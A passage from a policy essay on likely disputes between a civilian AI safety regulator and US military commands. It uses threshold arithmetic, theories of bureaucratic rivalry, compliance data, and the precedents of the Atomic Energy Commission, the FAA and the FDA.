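| 1% | Regulator | 10 | 5 | Wait |

Neither the command nor the regulator is acting in bad faith, but at 2% the command goes ahead when it should wait, and at 1% the regulator holds up a model that society would be better off using.

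The same arithmetic gives each body a threshold. If p is the chance of failure, h the share of the harm a body bears and d its share of the cost of waiting, then waiting is cheaper for that body when

p > 0.015 × d / h

Society is better off waiting when the risk is above 1.5%, but the regulator would wait at anything above 0.5% and the command only above 3%. The two therefore disagree whenever the risk is between 0.5% and 3%, and the regulator is right only when it is above 1.5%. A law that always favoured the same side would lead to the wrong decision in some of these cases.

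The threshold depends only on the ratio of d to h. A command that bore all the harm as well as all the delay would have the same threshold as society. Naval Reactors is close to that position, which may help explain its good record. A regulator can also become too lax if its superiors mostly blame it for delay. President Trump's 2025 order pushed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in that direction.

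The example favours safety reviews by assuming that waiting removes the whole risk. If waiting removed only half, society's threshold would double to 3%, and the command would be right to proceed at 2%. The example also assumes that everyone knows the chance of failure. Methods for testing frontier models are still unsettled, so one side could sincerely believe the chance was 1% and the other 2%, and each would probably trust its own estimate more.

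### Fights over territory

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought agencies mostly want autonomy rather than more money or staff. By autonomy he meant undisputed jurisdiction over an area of policy, with few rivals and few constraints from superiors. *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy* (Ellison, 1995) builds on Wilson and describes three ways agencies defend their autonomy: they avoid control by elected officials, resist other agencies that try to take over their work, and turn away jobs they don't want.

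Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, puts more weight on growth than Wilson does. According to Penn State's course notes on the book, *Cuban Missile Crisis Essence of Decision discussion*, most organisations define their health as growth in budget, manpower and territory. If Allison is right, we should expect the Pentagon to want to test civilian AI models as well as its own, whereas if Wilson is right, it would fight hard to keep outsiders away from its own systems but might willingly leave chatbots to someone else.

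Wilson supported his argument with striking examples of agencies passing up money or responsibilities. A policy consultant who writes as davekasten lists several in a review of Wilson's book *Bureaucracy*. The armed services accepted smaller budgets in return for less oversight by the Pentagon. The FBI did not want money for narcotics work, because it could not "solve" drug trafficking as it could a kidnapping. The Agriculture Department tried to give up the food stamp program, which made up two-thirds of its budget. Because Wilson chose these cases to make a point, they don't show how often agencies behave this way. The NSA's new power to decide which models count as covered frontier models doesn't show whether agencies seek more responsibility either, because the President assigned it.

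Both accounts predict trouble when two agencies have a legal claim to the same subject. Gersen's *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (2014) examines such shared powers in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. He calls one arrangement "either-or enforcement" and another "Mother-may-I". As the names suggest, either agency may act under the first, while one agency needs the other's permission under the second.

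In the numerical example, the choice between these arrangements determines which mistakes the government makes. Models with a chance of failure between 0.5% and 3% would all have to wait if the command needed the regulator's permission, but would all go ahead if either body could approve a model on its own. Congress might therefore settle much of the safety policy in a clause that looks procedural.

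Unclear boundaries can also set agencies against each other in court. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes such a case between the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees energy markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. It notes that overlap sometimes arises by accident when a new programme conflicts with an old one. An AI law could easily create this kind of overlap, since models are now part of many things that other agencies already regulate.

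Conflict over jurisdiction begins before a new agency exists. Zegart's *Flawed by Design* examines the creation of the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council in the late 1940s, and finds that rival departments had the expertise, patience and motive to weaken them. The Navy, War, State and Justice departments protected their own intelligence services, so the CIA started without the legal authority it needed to do its job. Navy opposition weakened the Joint Chiefs, whose poor design lasted almost forty years. An AI regulator would face a similar danger, because the defence establishment would probably advise Congress on any clause that affected it, and few members would know enough to contradict that advice.

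An agency that loses such a fight may still change less than it appears to. Ellison cites Daniel Mazmanian and Jeanne Nienaber's study of the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and other waterworks. After Congress passed a major environmental law in 1969, the Corps adopted new goals, reorganised and let citizens take part in its decisions. But it went on developing water resources as before, and at best some projects were "delayed or modified". The Pentagon could similarly adopt every safety procedure the Authority asked for without ever dropping a model it wanted to use.

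### Secret information

Officials can settle a dispute before it starts by controlling who sees the evidence. *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments* (Gelb and Halperin, 1972) describes how the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, and his assistant Richard Bissell won President Kennedy's approval for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. They stressed the plan's sensitivity, and Kennedy agreed to exclude most of the experts at the State Department and in the CIA itself. Dulles and Bissell also took their papers away after each presentation so that nobody else could study them.

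Dulles and Bissell also assured Kennedy that if the landing failed, the invaders could escape to nearby mountains and fight on as guerrillas. Fewer than a third of the men had any guerrilla training, and an almost impassable swamp lay between the beach and the mountains. A sceptic with the plan and a map could have raised the problem.

Secrecy causes trouble even when nobody means to mislead. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats civilian control of the military as a problem of delegation, like that between an employer and an employee who knows the job better. Civilian leaders decide how closely to monitor the armed forces. Officers then decide whether to follow the leaders' wishes or their own judgement, depending partly on how likely they are to be caught and punished. Feaver expects friction when leaders monitor closely but officers doubt they will be punished.

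An Authority with wide rights of inspection and no power to punish a military unit would fit that description fairly well. But Feaver also holds that elected leaders have a right to be wrong, meaning that officers should obey them even when the officers know better. On this view, a command that uses a risky model because the President ordered it to is doing its job, and a regulator that blocks the order may be the one defying elected leaders. Wilson's account ranks neither body above the other, since it treats both as agencies defending their work. Congress's role is crucial under Feaver's approach, because if Congress has required a safety test by law, the regulator is also carrying out the wishes of elected leaders.

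Allison popularised the saying that "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that an official's post predicts the policies they support. In *Informing the Leader*, Schub (2022) tested this on 5,400 texts from American crises during the Cold War, using human coding and automated text analysis. Officials from the State Department were as likely as those from the Defense Department to recommend aggressive military action, but their posts did affect what they told the President. State Department officials said more about an enemy's politics, and they expressed more uncertainty, largely because political facts are harder to observe than tanks or missiles.

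If the same pattern held for AI, the NSA would tell the President what a hostile state could do with a model, while the Authority would explain how the model might misbehave, probably with more caveats. A busy President might find the more confident adviser more useful, even if the Authority's doubts were justified. Schub's finding is weaker evidence about how far the two agencies would disagree on policy, because he studied advisers, who can adapt to what a President wants, whereas a regulator may have a legal duty to object.

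### Money, allies and shared suppliers

Ellison treats expertise and outside support as the two basic resources an agency uses to defend its autonomy. The Pentagon, which spends more than $800 billion a year, can afford more specialists than any AI regulator is likely to have, and its contractors and bases employ voters across the country. Most of the people a safety regulator protects don't know that it has protected them, so they are unlikely to lobby for it.

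Allies in Congress can help an agency even after it has lost administrative disputes and court cases. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, resisted environmental laws that stood in the way of its Tellico Dam. It lost a series of administrative disputes and court cases, and then Congress exempted the dam. A private company can also lobby for an exemption, but it usually can't present itself as part of the government.

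The regulator and the command would also compete for the attention of the same few companies. If the Authority told one of them to spend three months fixing a model, the engineers doing that work would be unavailable for a military project. The command, a powerful customer, would then have its own reasons to complain about the order.

Having few suppliers also makes the most severe penalties, such as revoking a charter, less credible. In a market with hundreds of firms, a regulator can close a bad one and expect others to take its place. The leading AI developers know they are harder to replace and may take more risks as a result. The dependence can also work against the command, because a company that objects to a military contract could cite the regulator's standards as a reason to refuse.

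### Emergencies and the President

In the numerical example, an emergency that raised the cost of waiting from 15 to 60 would multiply every threshold by four. Society should then wait only if the chance of failure is above 6%, but the regulator would wait above 2% and the command only above 12%. The range in which the regulator and the command disagree would grow from 2.5 percentage points to 10, when they had the least time to resolve the disagreement.

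A command can act on an order, while a regulator usually has to gather evidence and write down its reasons first. By the time the regulator reaches a decision, even a correct one, the command may already be using the AI model. Withdrawing a system that troops rely on is more disruptive than never issuing it, so each day of use makes the regulator's case harder to make. A regulator with emergency powers could sometimes move faster, but someone would still have to tell it that the military had started using the model.

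The dispute would then go to the President, and scholars disagree about how much that would settle. Halperin, in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, argues that what looks like a deliberate decision may be a "shaky compromise" between rival parts of the government. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, argues that this view hides the President's power. Presidents choose the heads of departments, decide whose advice they hear and can move work from one agency to another. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy overruled his advisory group when it wanted to bomb a missile base. In Krasner's view, agencies make policy on their own only when the President isn't paying attention.

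Zegart's history seems to contradict Krasner, because President Truman wanted a security system that worked and did not get one. The difference may be that Truman needed Congress to pass a law, while Krasner was mostly writing about decisions a President can make alone. Both situations would matter for an AI regulator, because rival departments could weaken its statute in Congress and the President could later overrule its daily decisions.

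*Trump v. Slaughter* makes Krasner's account more plausible for regulators than it was in 1972, since a President can now dismiss most of their heads. The President is a poor judge of whether a military operation should wait for a safety review, because the President also gives the command its orders and takes the political blame if the operation fails. Sending the dispute to the Attorney General doesn't remove this problem, because the President can dismiss the Attorney General too. The Justice Department (1987) advised that a presidential order required the Energy Department and the Tennessee Valley Authority to submit a legal dispute to the Attorney General, and that order covers arguments about which agency has jurisdiction.

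Krasner also objected that voters have nobody to punish if bad decisions come from the machinery of government, an objection that applies to any list of structural causes. He thought scholars had given Presidents a convenient excuse for the Vietnam War. Structural pressures make a conflict between the Authority and a command likely, but a President who allows a dangerous model to be used after reading the regulator's warning is still responsible for that choice.

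### When governments regulate governments

Most of these theories rest on case studies of famous decisions. There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether public bodies obey regulators as well as private companies do. Wilson and Patricia Rachal raised this question in their 1977 essay *Can the government regulate itself?*, carried by National Affairs. The essay opens with how hard it is for one government agency to change another's behaviour. They concluded that large public enterprises and widespread regulation might not be compatible.

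Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, used data from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to test whether public bodies break the rules more often than companies. They expected this for two reasons. A public manager has to win political support for the money that compliance costs, while a company can often pass the cost on to its customers. Penalties also deter public bodies less. They point out that the EPA could hardly put the US Navy out of business, and a fine on a public agency is paid with public money.

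The study compared public and private facilities in fields where they do much the same work. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. About 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities were public. The regression models controlled for differences between states and between years, and for factors such as earlier violations, facility size, and local poverty and unemployment.

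| Outcome | Public compared with private facilities | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any Clean Air Act violation in a year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority Clean Air Act violation | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking-water monitoring and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for a Clean Air Act violation | About 1% less likely | No |
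| Fine for a Clean Air Act violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Some of the effects are smaller than the percentages suggest. About 5% of facilities had a serious air violation in a given year, so a 20% increase adds roughly one percentage point. A public water utility had 0.18 more monitoring violations a year than a similar private one, or about one extra every five or six years.

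There is fairly good evidence that public bodies break the rules more often, but weaker evidence that regulators go easier on them, since only the result on fines was statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that statistical significance matters less here because their data cover nearly every facility of the kinds they studied. But a 1% difference in sanctions would be too small to worry about even if it were certain. When they widened the air analysis to all the large polluters that must report to the EPA, the gap in violations was no longer statistically significant, which they attribute to the variety of facilities in the larger group. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions.

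#### How far this carries over to defence

Only 137 of the 8,388 facilities were federal (15 power plants, 49 hospitals and 73 water utilities). When Konisky and Teodoro analysed this group separately, they still found a higher rate of violations, but their results on enforcement were mixed. They did not examine military facilities separately.

Of the two explanations, the one based on the cost of compliance doesn't fit the Pentagon well. A town that needs a new water treatment plant may have to raise its prices or taxes, but testing an AI model costs very little compared with the defence budget. For a command, the delay matters more than the money. The explanation based on weak enforcement fits better, because a regulator can't revoke the Army's licence, and few members of Congress would want it fined.

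Their theory also assumes that the regulator knows about every violation, but with classified AI it might know about almost none. A similar study of military AI could therefore find fewer violations by the Pentagon than by private companies simply because nobody outside the Pentagon had counted them. For this reason, the environmental data may understate noncompliance in defence, though a disciplined military organisation could follow rules better than a small-town utility.

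The study gives some reason to expect that an Authority with equal powers over developers and the armed forces would use them unequally. If a company and a command both misused the same model, the company would be easier to fine. Over time the regulator might concentrate on companies and treat the command's failures as outside its responsibility. Wilson described a similar drift towards easier work among workplace inspectors, who wrote up clear but minor safety violations rather than health hazards that were more serious and harder to measure.

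### The case for rivalry

Conflict between agencies is not always a fault in the design. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication can make government more reliable, just as a spare engine makes an aircraft more reliable. Suppose a defence tester and a civilian tester each miss 20% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of dangerous models will get past both.

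The gain from a second tester disappears if both bodies make the same mistakes. If they relied on the developer's own tests, or on the same NSA briefing, they could both miss the same unsafe models, close to 20% of the total. A second tester also brings more false alarms. If each body wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, independently of the other, and either can stop a release, together they will hold up 19% of safe models. Letting an objection trigger a further test instead of an automatic halt would keep much of the benefit while holding up fewer safe models.

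Rivalry can also be useful to Congress. Gersen argued in 2006 that overlapping powers may help legislators control agencies that know more than they do, because each agency then has a reason to develop expertise and expose the other's errors. An article by Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi discusses game-theoretic models of the same possibility, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. Zegart is far less hopeful. In her history, overlap came from departments protecting themselves, not from a plan to produce better information.

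Schub offers some of the best evidence for keeping several sources of advice. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, President George W. Bush heard little from the parts of the government best able to judge Iraqi politics. His administration then misjudged the country's sectarian divisions and how Iraqis would react to American troops. A President who heard about a new AI model only from the NSA might have equally predictable gaps in understanding.

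Many people in national security still see competition between departments as the main problem. A chapter from NDU Press (2016), the publisher of the Pentagon's National Defense University, says departments too often compete when they should collaborate. It recommends that Congress let the President appoint "mission managers" with authority over work that crosses departmental lines. This could stop two agencies from wasting months on a dispute over jurisdiction. It would also give the President another official who could tell the safety regulator to drop an objection.

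Rivalry also doesn't guarantee that anyone outside will hear the argument. In *The Rules of the Game*, a Time article about the Pentagon Papers (the secret history of the Vietnam War), Gelb describes the code officials followed: "You don't resign, you don't carry your case to the public". Officials who keep to that code may warn the President, but Congress and the public won't learn of the warning unless the law makes them disclose it.

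## Three American precedents

In November 2017 the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publicly criticised a plan to let the Pentagon authorise unapproved medicines for its own troops, and the FDA kept that power. Other civilian agencies have done less well in disputes with the military. The Atomic Energy Commission lost custody of nuclear weapons to the military over two decades, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still has to work around military exceptions to its safety rules.

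### Nuclear weapons and the Atomic Energy Commission

The United States ended the Second World War without a law on who should control atomic energy. The Army, which had built the bomb through the Manhattan Project, helped draft the May-Johnson bill of October 1945. The bill would have put a part-time commission and a full-time administrator in charge, and serving officers could have filled those posts. Scientists who had worked on the bomb organised against it because they feared that military oversight would hold back research, as The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts. White House aides objected that the President would have trouble directing part-time commissioners who chose their own administrator. The bill might therefore have given the commission more independence from the President but less from the armed forces.

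Truman at first supported the bill but came to agree that it gave the military too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill, introduced that December, put civilians in charge. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened the senators who wanted a military role, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg secured one through a Military Liaison Committee. Truman signed the McMahon bill on 1 August. It moved the Army's atomic work to five full-time civilian commissioners and gave the government a monopoly, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

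Congress gave the liaison committee more influence than its name suggests. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the commission had to consult the committee on every matter the committee thought had a military application. Each side had to keep the other fully informed. If the committee believed the commission was harming the work of the armed forces, it could complain to the Secretaries of War and the Navy. Either of them could take the complaint to the President, whose decision was final. The Act gave the commission no matching right of appeal. It also let the President order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces, and this clause eventually settled the dispute.

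The armed forces wanted to hold the bombs. They argued that crews needed to train with the weapons they would use, and that a handover during a surprise attack could go wrong. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, thought civilian control would mean little if soldiers held the bombs. The commission also considered its scientists the best people to maintain and improve the bombs. In July 1948, while Soviet forces were blockading Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer custody. Truman refused, telling the officials at the meeting that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon.

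Truman began to give way two years later, after the Korean War broke out. Early bombs came in two parts, a casing full of conventional explosives and a removable nuclear core, so he could send the casings abroad and leave the cores with the commission.

| Year | What the military received | What the commission kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Non-nuclear parts at bases abroad and on ships | All the cores |
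| 1951 | A small number of complete weapons for Guam | The other complete weapons |
| 1952 | All weapons abroad, and any it needed to hold at home | The remaining weapons at home |
| 1956 | The right to take more weapons in a defence emergency | Custody of those weapons in normal times |
| 1967 | All finished weapons | None |

In 1962, the White House aide Samuel Belk traced the first transfers in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, written for President Kennedy's national security adviser. Truman ordered the 1951 transfer without first consulting the Atomic Energy Commission, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog. The 1956 step went furthest in practice, because an agreement between the commission and the Department of Defense let named commanders, including the head of the Strategic Air Command, declare the emergency themselves. The President and the commission's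 chairman would hear of a transfer only after it had begun.

The armed forces prevailed because successive Presidents decided in their favour, which required no new statute. Changes in the weapons also helped them. The stockpile grew from about 50 bombs in 1948 to more than 31,000 in 1967, far too many for a civilian agency to hand out in a crisis. By the late 1950s engineers were also sealing the core inside the weapon, so the commission could no longer keep cores and weapons apart. Peter Feaver traces these changes in *Guarding the guardians* and calls the original arrangement "assertive" control, meaning that civilians do not simply trust officers to use the weapons as ordered.

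Civilians later found a partial substitute for custody. Congress had given its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed" of everything the commission did. The committee used this right vigorously, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. In 1960 committee members toured bases in Europe and found American weapons under very light guard. They pressed for locks that required a code to use a weapon, and Kennedy ordered them for weapons in Europe in 1962. The locks helped the President keep control of weapons that soldiers now held, though they did not restore the commission's control.

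Civilian status did not make the commission a good safety regulator either. It designed and tested the bombs, so it had its own reasons to play down their dangers. In the 1950s it assured people living downwind of its Nevada test site that the fallout would not harm them. Congress began compensating some of them in 1990. The commission acquired another conflict of interest in 1954, when Congress let private companies build reactors and made the commission responsible for both promoting and licensing the industry.

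In 1974 Congress abolished the commission. It gave the licensing of civilian reactors to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and energy research and weapons production to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. This separated regulation from promotion in civilian nuclear power but not in weapons. Weapons plants had no outside safety body until Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. Congress would repeat this mistake if it took away CAISI's promotional work but left military AI out of the new regulator's mandate.

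### The FAA and military flights

The FAA also arose from a conflict between civilian and military uses. In the spring of 1958, two collisions between airliners and military jets killed 61 people, and that August Congress gave a single civilian agency control of the airspace that both used. The FAA does not certify military aircraft or their crews. Military authorities may also deviate from its traffic rules when they decide an emergency or urgent military need requires it. They have to notify the FAA as early as they can and, if there is time, try to reach agreement with it on the deviation beforehand.

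The exception that has caused the most trouble recently concerns ADS-B, a tracking system. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In shows pilots where other aircraft are. Aircraft in crowded airspace generally have to broadcast, but the FAA lets government aircraft on sensitive missions turn the signal off. Pilots' unions and safety investigators want all aircraft in shared airspace to be visible. The military wants to keep some movements secret, especially around Washington, where its helicopter crews practise moving senior officials in an emergency. It also worries about the cost of new equipment.

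On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk on a training flight collided with an American Airlines jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gave Congress a detailed account in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). The NTSB investigates accidents but has no power to regulate.

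The helicopter's instructor told the controller he could see the jet and asked to take responsibility for staying clear of it, and the controller agreed. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but they didn't hear those words because someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds. The aircraft collided about 278 feet above sea level, on a stretch of the route where helicopters were supposed to stay below 200 feet. Although the helicopter was not broadcasting over ADS-B, the NTSB calculated that a collision-avoidance system using ADS-B In could still have warned the jet's pilots 59 seconds before impact.

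The investigators criticised the FAA more than the military. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first cites the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path, then its failure to review the route or act on warnings. The FAA had plenty of data. An earlier NTSB report counted 85 occasions in about three years when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Local controllers had also raised concerns.

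The Army knew even less about its own flights. It had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports, so its safety staff did not notice that crews regularly flew above the permitted height. The NTSB made 50 recommendations, including 33 to the FAA and eight to the Army (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026).

#### The fight in Congress

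In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required wider use of ADS-B in civilian and military aircraft and narrowed the military's exception. The Pentagon endorsed the bill, then withdrew its support the day before the House voted in February 2026, citing costs and "operational security risks". The sponsors replied that the bill already exempted certain classified flights, according to Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?* The House voted 264 to 133 for the bill, one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

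The House then passed its own ALERT Act by 396 votes to 10. The bill would give the military until 2031 to install collision-prevention technology and would exempt fighters, bombers, drones and other special-mission aircraft, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. The NTSB had criticised an earlier draft but accepted that the amended bill would address its recommendations. The victims' families still thought the bill was too weak because it relied on technology that was not ready and would invite requests for delay.

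On 17 November negotiators from the two chambers announced that they had agreed on the requirements for civilian aircraft, but they had not yet agreed on those for the military (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk crash*). By lobbying Congress rather than defying the FAA, the Pentagon has so far delayed the rules that would bind it.

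#### The El Paso closure

The FAA may also be able to act quickly against a military project, though the evidence for this is less certain. In February 2026 it suddenly announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, Texas, then reopened it a few hours later. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA and the military had dealt with a Mexican drug cartel's drone.

Unnamed officials gave another explanation for the closure, which was that the Pentagon planned to test an anti-drone laser (Lee and Boak, *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure*, 2026). Two people told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the Pentagon had let border agents use the laser earlier that week. A source told ABC News that the agents had shot down a balloon with it (*FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser*, 2026). The FAA and the Pentagon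 were due to discuss the laser's risks on 20 February, but the Army went ahead without the FAA's approval, according to DW's sources. A congressional source told NPR that the FAA had not finished its safety assessment (OPB, *The airspace around El Paso is open again*, 2026).

The closure certainly happened, and a dispute over the laser most likely caused it. However, the outlets may have shared some sources, and their accounts differ on whether the problem was a planned test or a laser that agents had already fired. If the reports are right, the FAA closed the airspace because it could not stop the use of the laser. This protected passengers but caused serious disruption for everyone except the laser's users. It is unclear what assurances, if any, the FAA received before it reopened the airspace.

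### The FDA and military medicine

The FDA's authority over military medicine grew, while the Atomic Energy Commission's authority over weapons shrank. Since 1962, companies have had to show that a drug works, not just that it is safe, before the FDA will approve it. Anyone testing an unapproved drug on people must follow the FDA's research rules. The armed forces had been approving medicines for their own use, but they had no general exemption from the 1962 law.

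The FDA and the military settled the details by agreement. *Enhanced Engagement* (Kelly, 2023) describes three of these agreements. Kelly advised the Army on FDA law and is sympathetic to the military's complaints. In 1964 the FDA let each service's surgeon general approve classified drug studies without filing the usual application. In 1974 it agreed to review urgent military requests quickly. In 1987 the Pentagon accepted the normal research rules, and FDA staff with security clearances took over the review of classified applications. The FDA therefore extended its oversight to classified research without a dispute over whether secrecy should exempt the military.

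#### The Gulf War waiver

The Pentagon wanted to protect troops from the chemical and biological weapons that Iraq was thought to have. Its best options included pyridostigmine bromide, a pill to take before exposure to nerve gas, and a vaccine against botulism. The FDA had approved the pill only for other conditions and had not approved the vaccine at all. Research rules therefore required each soldier's informed consent. The Pentagon argued that a commander could not send an unprotected soldier into danger or excuse one from the mission for refusing treatment.

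Pentagon officials considered writing their own rules without involving the FDA. Kelly thinks they may have gone to the FDA because they wanted a civilian agency to endorse their approach. In December 1990 the agency issued a rule allowing it to waive consent in combat, drug by drug and for a limited time. It granted waivers for both products on 8 January 1991, about a week before the fighting began. A federal appeals court upheld the rule that July.

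The Pentagon got its waiver but did not meet the conditions. Units kept poor records of who had taken what, and many soldiers never received the information sheet on the pills. The FDA found similar problems in 1997, when it examined the Army's use of an unapproved vaccine in Bosnia. In a letter to the Pentagon, it partly blamed a "discontinuity" in the chain of command. The Army's medical office had made promises that other commands had to keep. An AI regulator could easily run into the same problem if the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office agreed to conditions that a combat unit had never heard of.

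Veterans' unexplained illnesses made the waiver a political issue. In the late 1990s Congress required the military to tell troops when it gave them unapproved drugs, and took away the FDA's power to waive consent. Only the President can now grant a waiver, at the Defense Secretary's personal request. An executive order by President Clinton requires the FDA to report to White House advisers on whether the request meets its standards, and limits each waiver to a year.

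Soldiers could enforce these rules in court. In 2003 a federal judge temporarily barred the Pentagon from forcing the plaintiffs to take an anthrax vaccine without their consent or a presidential waiver. The dispute was over whether the FDA's licence for the vaccine covered inhaled anthrax. The FDA tried to settle that question with a new order, but the judge sent it back in 2004 because the public had not had a proper chance to comment. The Pentagon resumed compulsory vaccination only after the FDA had completed the process.

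#### The 2017 attempt to bypass the FDA

The next dispute began with freeze-dried plasma, a blood product that medics can carry without refrigeration and mix with water to treat a bleeding soldier. French forces already used it. American special operations troops had limited access under research rules, but the Pentagon feared that ordinary units would not have it if war broke out with North Korea. Representative John Shimkus complained in the House about an eight-year delay (*Authorizing Additional Emergency Uses for Medical Products*, Congressional Record, 2017).

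In 2017, the armed services committees put a clause in the annual defence bill that would have let the Defense Secretary authorise unapproved drugs and devices for troops abroad. The Pentagon would have had to consult a panel of outside experts and the FDA, but it could have ignored the FDA's advice. The committees' Republican and Democratic leaders supported the clause. The FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, and the leaders of the health committees opposed it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Controversy erupts over plan to let Pentagon use unapproved drugs on battlefield* (2017).

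Five former FDA commissioners (2017), who had served under Presidents of both parties, made two good arguments in a letter to the armed services leaders. First, the Pentagon's five-member panel would not have the raw data that manufacturers send to the FDA. Second, promising drugs often fail later. The FDA had recently published 22 cases in which large trials did not confirm encouraging results from smaller ones. The problem was effectiveness in 14 cases, safety in one, and both in seven. These cases show that an expert can be wrong about a product that already looks good, but they were chosen because they failed, so they don't show how often promising drugs fail.

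Congress passed the defence bill with the clause in it, and then passed a second bill to repeal the clause. President Trump signed both on 12 December 2017, so the Pentagon's new power lasted only hours. Under *Public Law 115-92* (2017), the FDA alone decides whether to authorise an unapproved product in an emergency, but the Pentagon received several things in return:

- It can now ask for emergency use against any specific, imminently life-threatening risk to American forces, where the old law covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
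- The Health Secretary, who oversees the FDA, has 45 days to decide whether a military emergency justifies such authorisations.
- The FDA must speed up its work on a product when the Defense Secretary properly asks it to.
- FDA officials must meet the Pentagon at least twice a year to review its products, and more often about blood products and vaccines.

The FDA authorised the French plasma for emergency use in July 2018, seven months after the law passed. Kelly (2018), in *Public Law 115-92*, calls the result a victory for both agencies, which seems fair. The FDA kept the power to decide, mainly because it had powerful allies on the health committees. But the Pentagon got the FDA to act much faster by threatening to take that power away. Without that threat, the plasma's authorisation might have taken longer.

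### Reach, information and arbiter

| | Nuclear weapons | Airspace | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reach | All weapons, until the President ordered a transfer | Shared airspace, with exceptions for military need | Soldiers' medicines as well as civilians' |
| Information | Each side had to inform the other | The FAA had warning data; the Army did not monitor its own flights | The FDA had manufacturers' data but poor records of military use |
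| Arbiter | The President | Mostly Congress | Congress, the courts, and the President for consent waivers |
| Result so far | The military took over | The military has kept its exceptions | The FDA kept the decision and sped it up |

Who settles disputes between the civilian agency and the military seems to matter most. When the President decided alone, custody of nuclear weapons moved to the armed forces step by step, with little public argument. The FDA's opponents had to win openly in Congress, where separate committees handle health and defence. Congress does not always side with the civilian agency, as the vote on the ROTOR Act shows, and in 2017 the armed services committees came close to winning. Still, an AI regulator would be better off if a non-defence committee were responsible for its statute.

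Three disputes can't prove this, and there are other explanations. Nuclear weapons were more important to military plans than plasma was, so a President would have been under more pressure to hand them over. The FDA also had expertise and data that the Pentagon would have struggled to reproduce. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar advantage in 1947 but lost much of it as the armed forces trained their own specialists. The Authority could expect the same if the NSA built a better testing team.

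Broad legal powers were not enough. The FAA had full authority over the helicopter route and did not move it, and the FDA could refuse a drug but could not tell which soldiers had taken it. In both cases the most important information concerned everyday use. Nobody was analysing the flight data that might have alarmed the Army's safety staff. For military AI, the equivalent information would be records of near misses, operators overriding a model, and changes made after delivery. A right of access to these records would achieve little unless the Pentagon also had a duty to create them.

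### Where AI differs

The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) argues that AI needs a clear federal system under which private companies can develop it, like the one Congress created for nuclear technology in 1954. The 1954 law did let an industry grow under federal supervision, but 20 years later Congress abandoned the structure the article praises, partly because one agency could not convincingly both promote and police an industry. Differences between the two technologies also limit the comparison.

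Private companies own the leading AI models. In 1946 the government owned every bomb and all the material for making more, so civilian control depended on which officials had custody of them. The Authority would start with no models in its custody and would depend mostly on its power over developers. Medicine is therefore the closest of the three precedents, because the FDA's power over soldiers' drugs rests largely on its power over the companies that make them. However, drug companies rarely make a product that the Pentagon considers essential to winning a war.

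Software is also easy to copy. When the Atomic Energy Commission handed over a bomb, it had one fewer in its vault, so both sides could keep track by counting. The 1956 agreement required commanders to return weapons promptly after an emergency. A similar promise about a model's weights would be almost impossible to verify, because a unit could return one copy and keep another. An emergency transfer of weights should therefore be treated as permanent, with the safety conditions settled beforehand. An equivalent of coded locks is more promising. A model that ran only on approved hardware would be harder to misuse, although someone who obtained the unprotected weights could run them elsewhere.

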